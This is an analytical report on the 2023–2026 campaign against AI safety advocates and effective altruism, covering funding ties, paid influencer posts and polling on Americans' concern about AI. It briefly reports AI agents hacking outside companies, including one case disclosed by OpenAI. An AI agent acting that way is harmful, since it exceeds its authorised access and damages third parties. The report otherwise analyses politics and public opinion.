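In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

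Critics told Politico that licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The article also introduced EA as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". That description helped readers recognise the movement, but Bankman-Fried had nothing to do with the alleged conflict of interest, because Moskovitz and Tuna were paying for the fellows.

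The article's main critics, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, did not oppose regulation. Both study AI, and they feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Others soon retold the story in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon listed fellows on its website. The conservative Washington Examiner later covered the fellowships too, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

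A month after Politico's report, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen saw the dispute as one between "accelerationists" and "doomers", according to Fortune (2023). He posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a name that plays on effective altruism. Fortune explained that Bankman-Fried had made effective altruism infamous. A newcomer could easily have thought the dispute was about a fraudster's philosophy, when the board had complained about Altman's honesty.

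### From the "Doomer Industrial Complex" to Trump's "hoax"

By 2025 some people in the AI industry were treating agreement among safety groups as a sign of a plot. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testimony, to several nonprofits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued it. One of those groups, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk. But groups that share a concern often object to the same decision without anyone organising them.

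In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk and argued that a few EA donors had put more than $1 billion into the field. Her list of donors included Moskovitz, by far the largest, and Bankman-Fried, whose fund had collapsed three years earlier.

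The funding exists, but Sacks gave weak evidence that it changed public opinion. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in their media, politics and experience of economic growth, so the gap doesn't measure the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. If he is right, the donors can't have caused most of the distrust.

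The attacks intensified in September 2026. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI that spread widely online, and that weekend the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". On 14 September, Trump published six posts on the subject. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him comparing fears of AI to the "Global Warming Scam" and calling opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

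The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, Scribner reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, according to Forlini.

Other critics extended the label to organisations that test AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) targeted METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, because METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. It also compared safety evaluators with the "censorship industry", its term for people who worked against online disinformation. A person's views on immigration have no obvious bearing on their ability to test an AI model, but they may matter a good deal to a conservative reader deciding whom to trust.

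The connections can also be very indirect. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, October 2026) examined the open letter in which about 1,300 AI company employees had called for a slowdown. The nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards had helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which collapsed more than a year before Hedley took that job.

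The letter is linked to Bankman-Fried through four steps, but a chain that long can connect almost anyone. If every person and organisation in a field had 20 such ties, with no overlap, four steps would reach 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 others. Real ties overlap heavily, so the real number is lower, but the field is also much smaller than 160,000. A patient critic could probably link opponents of regulation to Bankman-Fried in the same way.

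| Critic | Network | Charge | Bad association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy's fellows and grantees | Steering Congress towards distant risks and rules that suit big AI companies | Bankman-Fried |
| Sacks, November 2025 | EA donors and the groups they fund | Turning Americans against AI | Bankman-Fried |
| Foundation for Freedom Online, September 2026 | METR and other evaluators | Gaining control over AI companies | The "censorship industry" |
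| Wang, October 2026 | Organisers of the employees' letter | Using recent events to win support for a slowdown | Bankman-Fried's Future Fund |

The charge changed almost completely between 2023 and 2026. Critics first accused the network of helping AI companies through regulation. Trump later asked why AI companies wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both complaints could be partly true, since licences could slow every company but hurt small ones most. But critics have cited the same grants and friendships as evidence for both, which suggests that these ties don't establish much about anyone's motives.

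### Who spread the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the September 2026 attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned.

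Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of the backlash. He named Andreessen's venture capital firm, *All-In*, and two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But he also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who think safety warnings are industry hype.

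The spikes are weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so people who dislike AI safety would have posted more that week even if nobody had asked them to. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his results can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. A random sample of that month's posts about AI safety would be a better test, and finding accounts that used identical wording within minutes of each other would be stronger evidence of coordination. Johnston also has a side in this dispute, because he works for the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog.

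Model Republic, which published Johnston's analysis, later found stronger evidence that some posts were paid for. For *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), it traced web links that influencers had shared. Many passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. More than 80 influencers had used such links to promote at least two dozen sets of AI-related material over more than a year. Most didn't mention being paid.

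One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister organisation. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, but that doesn't prove the group paid for them. Only some of the material attacked "doomers". Many articles defended chip sales to China or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke", and three supported AI safety. Urban Legend declined to comment.

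Build American AI has also used other marketing firms. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, described an agency that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. These offers support the narrower claim that industry groups pay for political messages about AI, but the videos were not about EA.

### Fair questions about money

Paid critics can still raise good questions about funding. Someone who depends on one donor has a reason not to contradict that donor, even if the donor never asks for a favour. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has particular policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

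Horizon's director replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about AI. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. This gave readers good reason to ask whether Horizon picked fellows for their beliefs, but it doesn't prove that Horizon did, because Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity.

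Politico found a clearer lapse at RAND, a think tank that received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep his name and the document "off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the proposal wasn't final. Even so, people need to know who wrote a proposal to judge it fairly.

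Concentrated funding also makes agreement among organizations less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five think tanks each judge a policy correctly 70% of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If all five endorse it independently, the odds that it is good are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them follow the first because they share its funder, the odds are only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. In that case, the five endorsements count as one, but the reader has no reason to treat them as evidence against the policy.

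A grant can affect what a researcher chooses to study or publish, so none of these objections is guilt by association. A simple test is whether an objection would still hold if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Stretton's would, but a headline that merely puts Bankman-Fried's name next to a safety bill would lose its force.

The same objection applies to opponents of regulation. A think tank that Andreessen's firm pays has a reason to oppose rules on AI. In a forum discussion of another Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, one commenter complained that it treated industry lobbying as business as usual but philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". Companies at least have an obvious motive, so readers know what to discount. Philanthropists' motives are harder to guess, which is a reason to ask them for more disclosure but not to assume that their motives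 are worse.

Some groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate can keep their donors secret. Among opponents of regulation, Innovation Council Action doesn't have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, which found no record of the group spending money on federal elections. Leading the Future discloses all its donors because it is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must report who funds it. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, funds its election committees through a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the safety side for this, and the criticism is somewhat more credible because Transformer has itself received money from EA-linked donors.

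Industry groups have used those donors to dismiss Transformer's reporting. When the publication asked Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, to comment for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*, he answered that Transformer's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". That accusation may be a reason to check the reporting carefully, but it doesn't address where the nonprofit's money went.

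Critics also cite spending totals that are hard to interpret. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* report that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, and that $611 million went to political candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations. If the second figure is part of the first, nearly 90% of the money went to something else. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so the larger total is a poor measure of its influence on AI policy.

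### Whether the movement lost influence

At first sight, the attacks seem to have failed, since advocates found it easier to get what they wanted afterwards. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, fifteen days after his posts. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

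AI companies were also still willing to work with METR. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI included METR among its outside assessors the following month, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Both companies already knew METR's work, so a hostile article about the politics of METR's chief executive was unlikely to change their minds.

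Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, lead the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer.

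Without the attacks, the administration might have accepted binding rules instead of voluntary ones, so the accord doesn't show that the attacks failed. Republican leaders opposed regulation long before September, and the attacks shouldn't be blamed for the party's lack of support. Vice President JD Vance was already dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

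Other events also influenced policy. Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked another company, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems. Wang quotes him citing the hack as his reason. Falling share prices and anger about data centres gave politicians more reasons to act or at least appear to.

The events of May and June show that industry could weaken a safety policy without any scandal. A highly capable Anthropic model, Mythos, alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing new models for 90 days before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump then weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that a three-month delay would help China. The arguments Basu describes were about speed and competition. If Sacks could win in June by talking about China,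 his side may not have needed to bring up Bankman-Fried in September.

Advocates may have lost influence with Republicans while keeping it elsewhere. Basu reports a fear inside AI companies that people will come to see warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. Some advocates had seen this risk before September. In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Opponents have also tried to discredit such outreach. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes conservative campaigning for AI safety as the work of an "EA-funded machine". A Republican persuaded by the case for AI safeguards may still not want to explain that label to voters.

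Researchers could test this by counting Republican co-sponsors of AI safety bills before and after September 2026, and comparing the change with the change for AI bills that critics have never linked to EA, such as bills on children's use of chatbots. They could also send congressional aides the same auditing proposal, with a sentence about EA funding added to a random half of the copies, and compare how many aides in each group agree to a meeting. The second study would isolate the effect of mentioning EA funding, though aides might resent being studied without their knowledge.

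### The Heartland billboard

Using a notorious person to discredit a cause can also hurt whoever does it. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put up a billboard beside a motorway near Chicago. It paired the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" with a picture of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Heartland took it down within about a day.

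Several sponsors left anyway, including the insurer State Farm and the drinks company Diageo. Most of Heartland's Washington staff, who worked mainly on insurance, also left and founded another think tank. Forecast the Facts, which was urging sponsors to leave, estimated the loss at $825,000 or more, over a third of what Heartland had hoped to raise from companies that year. The billboard was probably not the only cause, since a leak of internal documents in February had already drawn attention to Heartland's donors, and General Motors had withdrawn in March.

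Heartland was vulnerable because it depended on companies that feared blame for its conduct, much as Hollywood studios depended on nervous banks and advertisers. Industry advocacy groups, unlike the Defense Department, also have sponsors to lose, and some of their donors run AI companies whose leaders have warned about the technology. Altman has given such warnings himself, so a billboard today that compared people who fear AI with the man accused of firebombing his home would also insult him.

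## Whether distrust of advocates lowers concern about AI

No published study appears to have directly tested whether attacks on people who warn about AI make the public take their warnings less seriously. The evidence on AI consists mostly of polls about its dangers that happened to be taken before or after a scandal. The closest precedent comes from climate science.

### The climate emails of 2009

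In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone posted online more than 1,000 emails taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. Bloggers and politicians quoted a few phrases, including one about a "trick" to "hide the decline", as proof that scientists had faked global warming. Several inquiries found no fabrication, though they criticised the researchers for being unhelpful to people who asked for their data.

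*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and early 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists also fell. The people who lost trust because of the Climategate emails were mainly conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

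The researchers tried to link the change to the emails by asking people who had heard the story how it had affected them. As with the Oxfam scandal, such questions probably exaggerate the effect, because someone who already thought global warming was a hoax could say the emails had made them more certain.

Anderegg and Goldsmith (2014), in *Public Interest in Climate Change over the Past Decade*, tracked Google searches for terms that suggest scepticism, such as "global warming hoax". Searches jumped after the leak, but the researchers found no effect lasting more than a few months. Searches measure curiosity better than belief, though, since someone who has decided that scientists are liars has no reason to keep searching.

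Another possible explanation for the fall in belief is the economy. *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) attributed most of the fall to the recession, partly because concern also fell in European countries. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) also gave the economy a large role, but found that concern followed what leading politicians said and how they voted as well. By autumn 2012, about 70% of Americans again thought global warming was happening.

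The emails therefore probably explain only part of a temporary fall, and their effect was largest among people already inclined to distrust the scientists. If AI follows the same pattern, a scandal's effect would appear first among conservatives, and a poll that reports only the national average could miss it.

### Concern about AI before and after the scandals

Small changes to a survey question can shift the answers by several points, so only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether concern has changed. In April 2023, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It asked again on 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman (YouGov, 2023). Later results are available for late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).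 YouGov finished another survey eight days before the attack on Altman's home (YouGov, 2026).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the months before and after that attack. It reports whether Americans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be positive or negative.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
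| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | Same | 43% |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Same | 36% |
| YouGov | 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | Same | 37% |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | Same | 43% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | Same | 45% |
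| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 41.9% negative |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 | Same | 39.5% negative |

With about 1,100 people in a survey, a change of less than roughly five points between two surveys could be due to chance. The first YouGov result also differs slightly from the rest. YouGov explained that the question came last of three, and that an earlier question about pausing AI development may have made people more worried.

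The series starts too late to show the effect of FTX's collapse in November 2022, but a British survey covers that period. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the release probably influenced opinions of AI much more than the bankruptcy did. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Any loss of concern caused by FTX would be hard to detect against a change that large.

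The effect would probably also have been small, because so few Americans know of effective altruism (EA). Even if everyone who knows of it had stopped worrying about AI, no poll in the table could have detected the change.

In November 2023, just after Altman's dismissal and Bankman-Fried's conviction, concern was three points lower than in April, a difference small enough to be due to chance or the different survey format. A larger fall, to 36%, came over the following year, perhaps because chatbots had become familiar and nothing terrible had happened. Concern then rose in 2025 and early 2026, after reporters had connected several killings with the Zizians and OpenAI had locked down its offices over a threat. If those events made people less worried about AI, something else increased their worry by more.

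The Annenberg survey is the best evidence on the April 2026 attack because the same 1,241 people answered before and after it. The share of them who expected AI's impact to be negative fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by about 12 points over the same four months, so the survey could detect changes in opinion. However, its question was about AI's general impact, not catastrophe. Someone might dismiss talk of extinction after the attack but still expect AI to be bad for the country.

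Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, although the April attack and the first weeks of the officials' campaign against EA fell between the two polls. The repeated question was again about everyday harm.

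### Polls taken during the September attacks

The most quoted figure from that month comes from the *Politico* poll, in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The polling company Public First conducted the poll online from 13 to 15 September, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Public First is separate from the campaign group Public First Action.

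Sputnik is not a reliable outlet, but its breakdown matches the published total of 63%. It reported that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and 46% saw a high or moderate risk. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds. Sputnik also reported that 48% favoured pausing work on more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue.

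The poll's interviews ran from the day before Trump's posts about the AI "hoax" to the day after them, so the poll can't by itself confirm Forlini's impression that anti-AI sentiment grew after the attacks on EA.

*Trump and AI* reports a second poll, of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September, just after the posts. Asked for their top priority on AI, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. Even among Republicans, 73% chose safety.

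The results of *Trump and AI* (2026) were published without the pollster's name. They closely resemble AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) in layout and method. That was a June poll from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, and it also had 1,007 likely voters. These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that the institute was behind the September poll too. If it was, the choice of question deserves some suspicion, since few people would say they cared more about innovation than safety.

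The 73% also doesn't show that most Republicans rejected the president's view, because 28% of Republicans in the same poll thought Trump himself put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Some respondents may have taken "safety" to mean protecting children from chatbots, and others preventing human extinction.

Other polls from the same weeks found similar levels of worry. Most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

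### Whether Trump's supporters changed their minds

In 2023, Republicans were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reported that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but that the parties were almost level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%.

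Democrats had become more pessimistic about AI than Republicans by the spring of 2026. In YouGov's survey just before the April attack, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively. This gap existed months before officials criticized EA by name, so their criticism can't have created it.

The clearest sign of a political divide is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which appears to date from September 2026. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In the later survey, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

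Conservatives' concern about AI held steady, possibly because they ignored the attacks on advocates. But without those attacks, it might have risen as much as liberals' did, in which case the attacks prevented a 19-point rise. Liberals aren't a neutral comparison, however, because some may have become more worried in reaction to Trump and several technology billionaires promoting AI. It is also unclear whether YouGov conducted the later interviews before or after Trump's posts.

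Some Republicans may have become less concerned about the pace of AI development. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

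The two polls were run by different pollsters, who worded their questions and recruited people differently, so together they can't measure a change over time. But Democrats answered similarly in both, so a difference in method could explain the gap only if it affected mainly Republicans. Trump had spent the previous two weeks opposing a slowdown, so his supporters could plausibly have changed their minds about the pace of development first. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll still thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

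No poll from October or November appears to have repeated an earlier question about AI danger and reported the answers by party, which could have settled the matter. An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, covered in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society and 42% good. Pessimism was therefore widespread five weeks after Trump's posts, but the poll does not show whether his supporters had become less pessimistic. The Annenberg survey could provide a better test if it questioned the same people a third time, because researchers could compare each Republican's answer with the one they gave before September.

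### Trust in the people giving the warning

No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI from different messengers. A related study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group.

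The test measured what might move people to act, so it doesn't show that they disbelieved the warning about extinction. The researchers also work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI. But if their result holds, a scandal involving people who warn of extinction would do little to weaken the messages most likely to move people to act, because parents' groups and trade unions can deliver those.

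Researchers could easily test whether distrust of a speaker lowers concern about AI. They would show every participant the same short warning, randomly attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, a company chief executive, a PauseAI campaigner or a researcher described as an effective altruist. Participants would then rate the speaker's honesty and the likelihood of the danger. If they rated the effective altruist as much less honest than the other speakers but thought the danger just as likely, the distrust would not have carried over to the warning.

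In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a risk several of those leaders had warned about. Many people must therefore distrust the industry's leaders but share their stated fear.

Distrust of campaigners might lower concern about AI even if distrust of AI executives does not. A person who thinks Sam Altman is reckless has more reason to fear what his company is building, so distrust of him can increase concern. Distrust of a PauseAI volunteer doesn't have this effect, because the volunteer isn't building anything. An executive's warning may also be more believable because it could hurt his own business, whereas critics can say that campaigners need alarming claims to raise money.

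In October 2024, Pew found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The question was about scientists in general, and people may have less confidence in AI researchers who work for large companies. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI campaigners.

People can also distrust what the president says about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and some of them may take the danger more seriously when he calls it a hoax.

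### Where people's concern comes from

People can learn to fear AI without listening to an AI risk advocate. They use the products, hear about layoffs, see fake videos and read about accidents. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, and 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race.

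In the Annenberg survey, Americans' views of AI differed much more by how much they used it than by party. In June and July 2026, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points. Some non-users probably avoid AI because they already dislike it, so using it may not be what makes people more optimistic.

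These fears also seem to reinforce each other. Rethink Priorities found in early 2025 that Americans who agreed that AI posed severe dangers also tended to worry about bias and privacy. The researchers suspected that some people tend to worry about AI in general, even though experts on these risks often disparage each other's work. If the researchers are right, a scandal among people who warn of extinction would remove only one of many reasons for concern.

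Real incidents can get more attention than years of warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no Google searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that families had linked to chatbots. Open letters from well-known scientists had produced no similar rise. As of September 2026, AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, which gave anyone who read about the hacks a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting an effective altruist.

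Company leaders have repeated the advocates' warnings to a much larger audience. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) observed that public fears mirrored warnings from the industry, including Dario Amodei's about jobs. The public's concern may therefore depend indirectly on advocates. If a scandal had discredited early writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2012, fewer executives might have taken the danger seriously and gone on to warn the public about it.

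### How slowly party cues can work

Most people don't study AI policy, so many will eventually adopt the positions of politicians they trust. Political scientists call the signals these politicians give party cues. The cues can take years to have much effect, because voters first have to notice that their party has a position. In mid-September 2026, 42% of Republicans told the anonymous pollster that they weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI.

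Opinion on climate change divided along party lines over about a decade. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) used Gallup polls that asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In 1997, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said yes. By 2008, the figures were 76% and 42%. A poll taken a few months after the 1997 climate talks in Kyoto would have shown little of this divide.

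The partisan gap on climate opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced, while Republican belief fell by only six points. The AI figures look similar, with nearly all the change since 2023 coming from liberals. National concern can therefore keep rising while the issue becomes partisan, and partisanship can still block legislation that needs votes from both parties.

Concern about AI may also be easy to change because few people act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A Republican who rarely thinks about AI gives up very little by adopting the president's view.

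Views on regulating AI already seem to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats still generally supported regulation, since 77% told Annenberg in February and March that the government had done too little. They had probably lost confidence in the people who would do the regulating.

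AI differs from climate change in ways that could slow or prevent a similar partisan split. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on global warming, but the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Conservatives also hear conflicting messages from their own side, since Steve Bannon wants superintelligence banned and Trump doesn't. And AI is changing much faster than the climate, so a serious accident could shift opinion in both parties before messages from political leaders have had a decade to divide them.

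## What groups do after a scandal, and what it costs them

A group that people connect with a scandal can deny taking part, distance itself from the culprit, disclose what happened and reform, or say nothing. Each response is meant to change a different belief. The experiments on these responses concern companies and charities, while the evidence on AI is mostly statements by organisations and their critics.

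| Response | Belief it is meant to change | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The group took part in the wrongdoing | People had not suspected the group |
| Distancing | The group and the culprit belong together | Records show a real tie |
| Disclosure and reform | The group would hide the wrongdoing or let it happen again | The admission is itself bad news, or few people hear about the reforms |
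| Silence | None; the group hopes people won't make the connection, or will forget it | People have already made the connection |

### Denial by innocent competitors

Roehm and Tybout studied how scandals spread between similar brands and tested whether an innocent competitor should issue a denial. A denial helped when people already suspected the competitor. Otherwise it could backfire, and they concluded that "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred". This is probably because a denial makes people think about the competitor and the scandal together, perhaps for the first time.

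*Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019) describes one test involving a pollution scandal at Nike. Participants who had first thought about how Reebok differed from Nike were less likely to suspect Reebok too. An innocent group may therefore do better to explain how it differs from the culprit before anyone accuses it.

The wording of a denial also matters. In *Alleviating Negative Spillover of a Brand-Harm Crisis*, Yu ran three experiments comparing "sensegiving" denials, which help people make sense of the situation, with "sensehiding" denials, which withhold information. Sensegiving denials reduced the damage more, and their advantage tended to be larger when the brand issuing the denial was closely related to the brand in crisis.

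Staying silent can also hurt a group once suspicion has spread. In 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America led to hundreds of reported illnesses and nine deaths. Sales of jarred peanut butter fell even though the jars were not part of the recall. Arway reports that Peter Pan, which advertised the safety of its product, lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy, which kept quiet, lost 54%. Two brands are too few to show that advertising made the difference. Peter Pan also had improvements to advertise that Skippy did not, because it had gone through its own contamination crisis in 2007.

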